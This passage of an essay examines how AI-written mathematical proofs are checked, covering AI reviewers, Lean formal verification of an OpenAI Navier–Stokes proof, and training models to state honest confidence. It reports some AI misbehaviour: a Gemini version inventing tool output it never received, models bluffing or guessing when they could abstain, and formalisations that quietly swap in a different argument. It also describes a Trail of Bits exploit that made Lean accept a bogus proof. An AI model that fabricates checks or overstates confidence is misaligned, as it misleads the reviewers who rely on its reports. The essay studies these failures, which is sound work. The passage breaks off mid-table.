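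Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each accepted fact has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 499 are right is then 0.999^499, or about 61%. If the checker missed twice as many errors, it would be about 37%. The theorem may still hold if a fact is wrong, since such errors can often be repaired. But an increase in the checker's miss rate that would be hard to notice on any single page can make a long proof much less likely to be sound.

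### AI reviewers

Many mathematicians now run an AI check on a paper before they post it. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Tim Gehrunger, Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports a study that may show the effect of these checks. Gehrunger and colleagues had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, where mathematicians post their work before publication, and search for counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and graded.

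| Worst problem found in the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |

About 39 papers in the earlier group had major errors, compared with 2 in the later group. If the true rate had not changed, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But with only two cases, the later rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

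Gehrunger thinks that authors had probably run AI checks and fixed what they found. A more worrying explanation, which Gehrunger also offers, is that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that an AI helped to write. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI, so part of the fall could come from the checker missing more errors. Both explanations predict the same figures, but an experiment could separate them by planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written papers and seeing which ones the model finds.

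The search for counterexamples can't detect an invalid proof of a true theorem, because a counterexample only shows that a theorem is false. This matters because the warning about tone is mainly about proofs. The eleven OpenAI preprints, for example, had mistakes in their proofs even though their main conclusions were sound.

An AI reviewer whose objections are correct can save a great deal of time, because confirming that a lemma fails in a particular case takes minutes, while verifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, and a co-author had noticed it a few months earlier. But Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many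 mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

AI summaries of possible issues also helped the human judges who graded the AI proofs in the Open Proof Corpus, a 2025 collection. Such a summary is more useful than softer wording because it shows the reader where to look. But it could discourage judges from looking anywhere else, as a missing alarm did in the flight simulator.

The appearance of a proof can mislead AI reviewers too. ProofGrader sometimes gave flawed solutions high marks, and the AI judges tested in QEDBench rewarded proofs of false statements. An AI reviewer that gives credit for a proof's form will tend to miss the same errors as a hurried human.

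The reviewer's task matters a lot. In OSVerify, one agent splits the proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and a second agent judges each one as unreal, minor or substantial. Neither is simply asked whether the proof is correct. The system therefore has to name a particular fault to object, and a general impression that the proof looks good is not enough to dismiss that fault.

OSVerify's developers compared it with simpler methods, using a deliberately weak model to imitate cases where the problems are too hard for the checker. They allowed each method to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs and measured how many of the invalid ones it caught. The table gives the results for solutions to Putnam competition problems and First Proof problems.

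| Method | Invalid Putnam solutions caught | Invalid First Proof solutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | 0% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single verdict could stay within the 5% limit only by passing every proof. Because the limit applies to all the methods, the differences between them come from distinguishing valid proofs from invalid ones better, not from rejecting proofs more readily. In Sun's comparison of checking procedures, either could have explained the differences. Even the best version missed more than a third of the invalid research proofs, although a stronger model would presumably miss fewer.

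### Who will read the proofs

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton doubt that better checking can solve the problem. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to the October release. Producing a proof now takes almost no effort, but understanding one still takes a person's time, which is limited. If companies flood the literature with papers, they write, people will not be able to separate the good ones from the bad fast enough to keep up.

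One proposal is for a company to choose one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain it and answer questions from the audience. This would be a good test of a proof that relies on assertion. In the old joke about "proof by intimidation", the reader is alone with the text. A speaker has to supply the missing step or admit to not having it, though speakers can be intimidating too.

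Some of their criticism of the release goes too far. They write that OpenAI withdrew and revised papers quietly, but the company announced the withdrawals in the same public repository. They also say a paper is practically useless if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. That may be true of many October papers, but Kun and Thom found enough in the August construction to build on it.

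Refereeing an ordinary paper typically takes nine hours. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would take about 6,500 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. AI papers may well take longer, and many are long. There are enough mathematicians in the world to do this much reading, but only a few are qualified to judge any given paper, and they have their own work to do.

Kallel and El Louadi made this point before DeMillo and Lipton's paper appeared, using two of OpenAI's results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in the plane. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof that they had verified themselves. In the dispute over Connes's conjecture, by contrast, no qualified specialist appears to have come forward in four weeks to settle the question.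 OpenAI's records for the August results list an AI agent as the reviewer.

The best reply to DeMillo and Lipton is to accept that attention is scarce and try to spend less of it on each error, as Castillo-Ramirez's checks did. Suppose an AI reviewer raised five specific objections to each of the 372 results and a specialist needed ten minutes to check each objection. The specialists would spend 310 hours in all, compared with more than 3,300 if they refereed one paper on each problem in the ordinary way. Ten minutes is optimistic for objections to research at this level, but even an hour per objection would take less time than ordinary refereeing.

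The social process that DeMillo and Lipton defend also misses errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated theorems from 50 papers in one of the most respected journals in mathematics into Lean, then had AI models look for mistakes. In 7 of the 50 papers, the theorem was false as printed because the paper left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In 11 others, the researchers had made a mistake in their own translation and missed it in their manual review.

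An expert reader supplies most of those missing assumptions without noticing, so the gaps don't mean that the journal's important theorems are wrong. But they show that close human attention and AI review find different problems, which is a reason to use both. Different AI reviewers probably also find different problems, since OSVerify found some in the eleven OpenAI preprints that the company's own review had missed.

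DeMillo and Lipton could fairly answer that this only works for errors that a reviewer flags. If specialists read only the passages that an AI has questioned, nobody reads the rest. A persuasive but false step that the AI reviewers missed would stay in the literature until someone tried to use it and found that it didn't work.

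## Formal verification and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

An AI reviewer can miss a false step because the text around it reads well. Lean avoids this problem because it checks only the formal proof. In September 2026 OpenAI published a Lean proof together with a paper that settled a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't follow the paper at every step, so it's still unclear how far readers can trust the written argument.

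### How Lean checks a proof

A person or an AI first writes a formal statement of the theorem in Lean's language, and then a proof. Here is a short example, which relies on Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of formal mathematics:

```
theorem factors (x : ℝ) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by
  -- Clearly, this is true.
  ring
```

The first two lines state that the equation holds for every real number *x*. `ring` calls a tactic, a small program that looks for a proof of a certain kind of statement, in this case by multiplying out the brackets. Lean skips the line with two dashes, which is a comment for human readers.

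Lean still accepts the proof if the author changes the comment to "I doubt this". But if the author moves the square to the other bracket, making the right-hand side (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², Lean reports an error whatever the comment says. The new equation is false, since at *x* = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1.

When `ring` succeeds, it produces a proof term, a single expression that contains every logical step. Lean treats each statement as a type, which specifies what a proof of that statement must look like. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every *x* is a function that takes any *x* and returns a proof for that *x*. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the statement. If the two match, the proof is valid.

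Nobody has to trust the tactic or the AI that produced the term, because the kernel should reject the result if the tactic has a bug or the model writes nonsense.

An author who hasn't yet proved a step can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean gives a warning and checks the rest. *The Shape of Math To Come* describes a method in which one AI agent writes an outline with a `sorry` after each intermediate claim, and another tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof.

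In a written proof, "by standard arguments" may stand for a routine step or for one the author can't supply. In Lean, a `sorry` always marks a missing proof, so it is in effect a hedge exactly where one is needed. It is easy to find because Lean has a command that lists every assumption behind a theorem. Reservoir's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, the page of a project on the same fluid equations, reports that this command listed Lean's three standard axioms and no `sorry`.

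### The argument for checking everything

*The Shape of Math To Come*, which imagined an AI that writes 100 papers a day, goes on to suppose that 99 of them are correct. Its author, Alex Kontorovich, still would not rely on such a system. He would have to read all 100 papers to find the wrong one, and might miss it. He would much rather have an AI that wrote ten papers a year, each with a formal proof. (He also sits on an advisory board for the organisation that develops Lean.)

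Kontorovich grants that a 1% error rate may be lower than that of the published literature, but he thinks readers have better ways of telling which human papers to trust. He quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, who feels less motivated to read AI-written papers properly because language models will readily "paper over any or all cracks in the argument".

The argument is strong for an error rate of 1%. Someone who builds on 69 such papers has only an even chance that all of them are right, if the errors are independent. But Kontorovich goes too far in saying that even 99.999% accuracy would leave the tool unusable. With that accuracy, the chance that all 69 are right is 99.93%, which is probably better than mathematicians can expect from 69 papers by their colleagues.

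Klowden and Tao see formal proof as a possible remedy for papers that have become too long to check line by line. They also expect it to change how people write. Instead of writing "by standard arguments", one of the phrases that readers find hardest to challenge, an author could have an AI produce a justification that people can read and a computer can check.

### What formalisation costs

The main objection to formal verification used to be the labour it required. Cook (2026) writes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof took five to ten times as long as writing it. In September 2025, Kontorovich could not even state in Lean most of the theorems that interested him, because nobody had formalised the definitions they depend on.

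Autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean, has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. The community project that Buzzard leads had expected the work to take years. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and took about six billion output tokens. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it.

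Smaller projects no longer need a company's resources. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. Buzzard told Anthropic that such techniques will reduce referees' workload and make it possible to check AI-generated mathematics rigorously, which is "typically an extremely costly human-led process".

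The results are harder to reuse than this suggests. According to Anthropic's technical note, the Fermat code is mostly machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Formalizing proofs in some fields also still takes a lot of code. *The Shape of Math To Come* puts the usual ratio at 4 to 10 formal lines per written line, while a reader of the blog Computational Complexity reports ratios of around 1,000 for some recent results about Turing machines, the standard theoretical model of a computer. The length of the code matters much less to the mathematician, though, when an AI writes it.

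### The Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* − *ν*Δ*u* + ∇*p* = *f*, and ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, *p* is its pressure, *ν* is its viscosity (internal friction), and *f* is an outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

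OpenAI proved that, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that makes the speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound as *t* approaches 1, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. This is alternative C in the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of four statements that would each settle it.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version. In Quanta's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the whole effort cost several million dollars in computing.

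Because of the Lean proof, mathematicians could be confident in the theorem on the day of the announcement, before anyone had refereed the paper.

Lean can also show that a badly written proof is correct. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working with AI on closely related problems, and by 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster said the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous I have ever read". They brought their announcement forward because news of their progress had reached OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop". A referee who relied on first impressions might have rejected it.

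They also held back another result because its Lean check had not finished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says that Lean now works as a time stamp, letting people claim a theorem before they have explained it properly. If the explanation comes later, or an AI writes it separately, someone must check whether it matches what Lean verified.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

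In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how the two can differ. Their simplest example is the claim that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this written proof: *p* has a double root at −1 and a single root at 1, so *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and neither factor is negative in that range.

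This is the false factorisation from the Lean example above. The last step is also wrong, because *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. The claim is still true, because the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square is never negative and *x* + 1 is at least 0 in this range.

Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to write "this argument", meaning the faulty one, in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the model had turned the written proof into Lean might well conclude that the written proof was right.

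The usual procedure makes this likely. An AI drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts it. Lean never compares the draft with the written text. If a written step is false, the AI can finish only by replacing that step.

Bastounis and colleagues then found two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which is about functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a function *F* whose average is zero, the lemma finds another function, written *N*⁻¹*F*, whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*. It then limits how large the derivatives of *N*⁻¹*F* can be. If ‖*G*‖ᵣ stands for the largest value reached by *G* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*, the two versions are:

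| Version | Bound |
|---|---|
| Paper, equation (8.19) | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄ |
| Closest Lean theorem | ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K* ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅ |

*C* and *K* are constants that may depend on *m* but not on *F*. The paper's version requires four more derivatives of *F* than it controls, and the Lean version requires five more. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker and does not prove equation (8.19).

The paper's version is still right. Any such *F* is a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole numbers *k* as its frequency. Controlling *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* limits each wave's size to a multiple of |*k*|^(−*m*−4). Finding *N*⁻¹*F* adds at most one factor of |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives of the result adds up to |*k*|^*m*, which leaves |*k*|^(−3). The number of frequencies at a distance of about *r* from zero is proportional to *r*, so the total is at most a multiple of the sum of *r* × *r*^(−3)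 = 1/*r*², which is finite, and four extra derivatives are therefore enough. The Lean proof uses a cruder general estimate that needs a fifth, but the main theorem still follows.

The other mismatch is in equation (10.19), part of an argument that two solutions must be the same. The paper bounds an integral using only the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also involves how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof also derives its bound differently, without the published theorem that the paper cites here, so Lean has not checked whether the paper applies that theorem correctly.

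Bastounis and colleagues state that they are not claiming OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They argue that it needs the same peer review as any other proof. GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in about three minutes, although they had told it where to look and what they suspected. They write that checking by hand is "delicate and highly time consuming".

### What a Lean proof implies about the paper

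A written proof of a false theorem must be wrong, and the formal proof in Lean rules out that case by showing that the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the correctness of the formal proof gives no information about the correctness of the written one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 100 long AI-written papers, 75 are right, 15 give a wrong proof of a true theorem, and 10 claim something false. If an AI can find a Lean proof of every true theorem, 90 of the papers will have one. Of those 90, 75 are right, which is 83%, compared with 75% of all the papers.

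The rise is larger if a faulty paper gives the AI little help. If the AI succeeds with 90% of the papers that have a correct proof but only 30% of the 15 with a wrong one, about 94% of the papers with a Lean proof have a correct proof of their own. But a stronger model needs less help, and once it can replace any faulty argument with its own, the figure falls back to 83%. So as models improve, a successful formalisation becomes weaker evidence that the paper's own argument works.

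For many purposes this doesn't matter. Someone who only wants to use the Navier–Stokes theorem can rely on it even if the paper contains a slip. But anyone who wants to use equation (8.19) elsewhere has to check the paper's calculation, because they can't cite the Lean proof in support. Mathematicians often read a paper for its methods, so they will often need to make such checks.

### Proving the wrong statement

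A human reader must also check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Klowden and Tao give the example of Fermat's last theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. By convention the natural numbers here start at 1. If an AI allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and the AI could produce a valid formal proof that the theorem is false.

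Lean's treatment of undefined expressions makes such slips easy. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. *The Shape of Math To Come* gives the example of the statement that for any positive number ε there is a natural number *N* with 1/*N* < ε. In ordinary mathematics, this means that 1/*N* can be made arbitrarily small. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, so *N* = 0 satisfies the statement for every ε. The formal theorem is true, but it establishes nothing about large *N*.

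More famous statements could have gone wrong in the same way. The Riemann zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to assign it one. If that value had been 0, the usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false in Lean simply because of the assigned value. The people who formalised the function worked out that the value is not 0.

Bastounis and colleagues describe a text that defines a number as the smallest *n* for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, no such number exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. An AI can therefore translate the definition into Lean and prove statements about the "number" that Lean accepts.

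They prove that no AI can always tell whether a definition of this kind refers to anything. The problem is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This rules out a translator that gives the right verdict on every text, but not one that handles nearly all real papers and abstains when unsure. Human referees can't solve the general problem either, but they can ask the author to prove that the number exists.

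Checking that a formal statement matches the intended one is easier than checking that two proofs match, because the statement is usually short. A mathematician who can read Lean may need to check only a page or so of definitions, even if the proof is millions of lines long. A famous theorem may also have an independent formal statement to compare with. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's last theorem matched the one already in Mathlib.

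AI can help with new statements too. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each claim, and it disproved an embarrassing number of the claims Kontorovich had drafted for one project. Usually he had left out an assumption and could quickly see which one. Christian Szegedy, who leads a team that builds autoformalisation systems, told him that wrong formal definitions don't matter, because mathematicians will discover and correct the ones they use. Kontorovich disagrees. Szegedy is probably right about the long run, but a referee has to judge a paper now, when its wrong definitions may not yet have been found.

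### What "verified" tells a reader

Lean reliably catches errors inside the formal proof, such as a wrong sign, a forgotten case, a theorem cited without a needed assumption, or an unproved step introduced with "clearly". These include the ones hurried referees are most likely to miss. People still have to judge whether the statement is the intended one, whether the written argument is sound, and whether either is worth reading. Klowden and Tao worry about "odorless" proofs that pass every check but give the reader very little insight.

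The word "verified" does not make this division clear. In the repository for its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI describes the Lean files as formalisations of the paper's *results*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls them a formalisation of the *argument*, and adds that a Lean proof removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics. That is true of the theorem but not of the paper's argument, which differs from the Lean proof in at least two places.

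A genuine check mark from Lean can mislead someone who doesn't check further. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company got Lean to mark a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem. The company exploited a function that extracts part of a piece of text. For one absurd input, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, while the compiled program returned the whole original. Lean could therefore "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

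The trick depended on an option that lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel, and Lean's list of assumptions showed this. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. A reader of Computational Complexity comments that a wrongly coded statement is a more likely problem than a bug of this kind, which seems right for proofs that nobody designed to cheat.

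Sometimes a model reports a check that never took place. *The Shape of Math To Come* describes an experimental version of Google's Gemini that was asked for the genus of a curve. It wrote suitable code for a mathematics program and reported the answer as 1, but the correct answer was 2. Someone had accidentally switched off the model's access to outside tools, so it had made up the program's output. If a model merely writes that Lean has verified a proof, that is also only an assertion. Readers can run the check themselves, as Buzzard did.

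Specialists have quickly caught at least one case of overclaiming. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in the spring of 2026, Meta announced it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta reported in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had a formal version. A Lean user who examined these versions wrote that none was accurate. Meta had used mainly other AIs to check that the translations were faithful.

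These cases show that the label can be misleading, but they don't measure its effect on how mathematicians read. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it would be good if a Lean label did the same. But those sources were relevant to the answer people were judging, whereas a Lean proof may verify only the theorem and not the written steps.

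A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give mathematicians written proofs of true theorems, some with a planted error, and tell half the readers, truthfully, that Lean has verified the theorem. If those readers missed more errors, the label would be making them less careful, as people fear a confident tone does. Meanwhile, authors could state for each lemma whether Lean has checked that exact version, so readers know what they still have to check themselves.

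## Whether and how to train the tone of AI proofs

If Lean has not checked a written step, the reader has little besides the model's wording to judge how well founded it is. Developers could train models to make that wording more informative. Models already write "clearly" before false steps as well as true ones, so it is confusing to describe the aim as decoupling tone from correctness, as people sometimes do. A developer could reconnect tone to correctness, so that "clearly" was again evidence that a step is right, or make the tone uniform and tell readers about doubts in some other way.

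### One false step, written in three ways

Suppose a model is writing a proof about a sequence of functions *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃, … defined between 0 and 1. It has shown that *fₙ*(*x*) approaches *f*(*x*) at every point *x*. It then writes, "Clearly, the integrals of the *fₙ* converge to the integral of *f*."

This doesn't follow. Let *fₙ* equal *n* between 0 and 1/*n*, and 0 everywhere else. At any given point the value is 0 once *n* is large enough, so *f* is 0 and so is its integral. But each *fₙ* has integral 1, because its graph is a rectangle of height *n* and width 1/*n*. The step would be valid if the proof had also shown that all the functions stay below some fixed bound.

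Here is how a model with some doubt about the step might write it under three designs:

| Design | The step |
|---|---|
| Wording that tracks the chance of being right | "The integrals of the *fₙ* probably converge to the integral of *f*, but I am not sure of this." |
| Neutral wording with a separate score | "The integrals of the *fₙ* converge to the integral of *f*. [Confidence in this step: 35%]" |
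| A declared gap | "Gap: I need the integrals of the *fₙ* to converge to the integral of *f*. I have shown only that *fₙ*(*x*) approaches *f*(*x*) at each *x*, which is not enough in general." |

A model that can't fill the gap could also abstain, by saying that it has no proof.

All of these designs depend on the model doubting the step. If it gives the step a 97% chance of being right, the reader will see something close to the original under any design. When the model does doubt the step, the declared gap is the most useful, because the reader learns what is missing and somebody may be able to supply it.

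Hedged wording is the least precise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people express doubt. Speakers and listeners take "possible" to mean a probability anywhere from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, so a referee who reads "this may need a further argument" can't be sure the writer has any doubt. When Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models, the match between the models' expressed certainty and their actual correctness ranged from perfect to the reverse of what it should be.

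Numerical scores are clearer, though Ulmer and colleagues warn that they can suggest more precision than the speaker has. The neutral prose around them is also a problem, because Rathi and colleagues found that people relied most on plain statements with no words about certainty. A proof step in neutral wording may therefore persuade readers more than one with "clearly" in it, so this design works only if readers look at the scores.

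### A reward for honest confidence

The usual reward for mathematics, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, gives a model no incentive to state its confidence honestly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer. Its reward was the usual 1 or 0 minus the squared difference between *q* and that number. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

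A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

*p*(1 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The last form shows that honesty is optimal. Once the model has chosen its answer, *p*² is fixed, and any gap between *q* and *p* lowers the reward. If the model has a 0.3 chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 0.95 earns 0.09 − 0.65², or about −0.33. Small exaggerations reduce the reward only slightly, and stating 0.4 still earns 0.08.

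Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing, while an answer with a 0.3 chance of being right and a stated confidence of 0.3 would lose 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier methods created this incentive to give wrong answers.

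The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two separate experiments. One used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, but with some of those paragraphs removed. The other used mathematics problems with known answers. The table compares RLCR with training on the usual reward. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

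| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, usual reward → RLCR | Calibration error, usual reward → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 37 → 3 |
| HotpotQA | Six other question sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 46 → 21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 26 → 10 |
| Mathematics | Five other question sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 49 → 25 |

So training the model to state its confidence honestly barely reduced its accuracy on the kind of question it had trained on. Asking for honesty without training for it helped much less. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on the usual reward to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, the error in its stated confidence on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34.

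Even with RLCR, the error on unfamiliar questions was above 20 points. This matters for research mathematics because a new theorem usually resembles a model's training problems less than a test question does.

A model can also be well calibrated without helping a reader find mistakes. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer to mathematics problems, the RLCR model gave the right one higher confidence about 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. A separate model trained only to judge the answers did so 78% of the time. If confidence in the steps of a proof were no better than this, a referee who read only the low-confidence steps would miss many errors.

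The method also requires checking whether each answer was right. A program can do that for a numerical answer, but not for a written proof. To train honest confidence in proofs, a developer needs a way to grade proofs, and to train it for each step, a way to grade steps.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on public tests, so a test can encourage bluffing even if the training reward doesn't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam where wrong answers lose no marks, so leaving a blank never helps. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

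They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. On average, a model then gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. (At 0.75 it costs 3. The 2025 paper gives this as 2, a slip that most readers probably pass over.)

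In a follow-up to that paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked four models 4,326 factual questions. They also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

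| Model | Right answers, without → with the precaution | Wrong answers, without → with the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The precaution prevented many more wrong answers than right ones, but every model would rank lower with it if only right answers counted. When the questions included the penalty for errors, the precaution raised all four models' scores at every penalty level. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

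By late 2026 leading models differed widely in how often they guessed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. In November the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. A few weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

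Suppose for illustration that both models knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. At those rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 24 wrong answers, or 28% of all the answers it gave, and Gemini 4 Argon would give about 2, or under 3%. A low rate isn't proof of good judgement, though, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. The figures also concern facts, not proofs, and a model that can tell it doesn't remember a date may not be able to tell that a lemma is false.

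Differences this large suggest that frequent guessing is at least partly a result of how developers train their models, and that they can reduce it. Until recently, though, developers had trouble training one model to guess more or less on request. In an earlier attempt, the prompt stated a threshold *t* and the training reward penalized wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*), but the model ignored the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The training method compared several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the spread, which removed the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose half the answers are right and earn 1 point each. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4 and the spread is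 5, so the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1.

Without the division, and with smaller rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable, the model learned to follow the threshold. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, raising a low threshold removed many wrong answers and almost no right ones.

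The model still fell short of the requested 90%. A larger model trained in the same way met every threshold on school mathematics, but on a set of obscure factual questions, of which it could answer only 8%, its accuracy averaged 37 points below the threshold. If the same happens with proofs, a request for "only proofs you are 90% sure of" will work best on theorems the model can usually prove, where the request is least needed.

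Aletheia abstained on some of the First Proof problems, an early case of abstention in research mathematics. Some of the solutions it did offer had serious faults, so a system's proofs still need checking even if it abstains on hard problems.

### Rewarding a model for finding its own gaps

Shao and colleagues came closest to training the declared-gap design. Their model, DeepSeekMath-V2, writes a proof and then an evaluation of it. The evaluation must explain whether each key step, or each step the model had doubts about, is correct, and end with a score on the verifier's three-point scale. The researchers tell the model that it is fine to present unresolved problems, that the worst response is a wrong proof that it claims is right, and that they will detect and penalize cheating.

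The proof's score from the AI verifier makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the evaluation makes up 24%. The evaluation earns more when the model's score for itself is closer to the verifier's, and when the faults it lists are real. These are the rewards at the extremes:

| Verifier's view of the proof | Model calls it correct | Model calls it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.76 |
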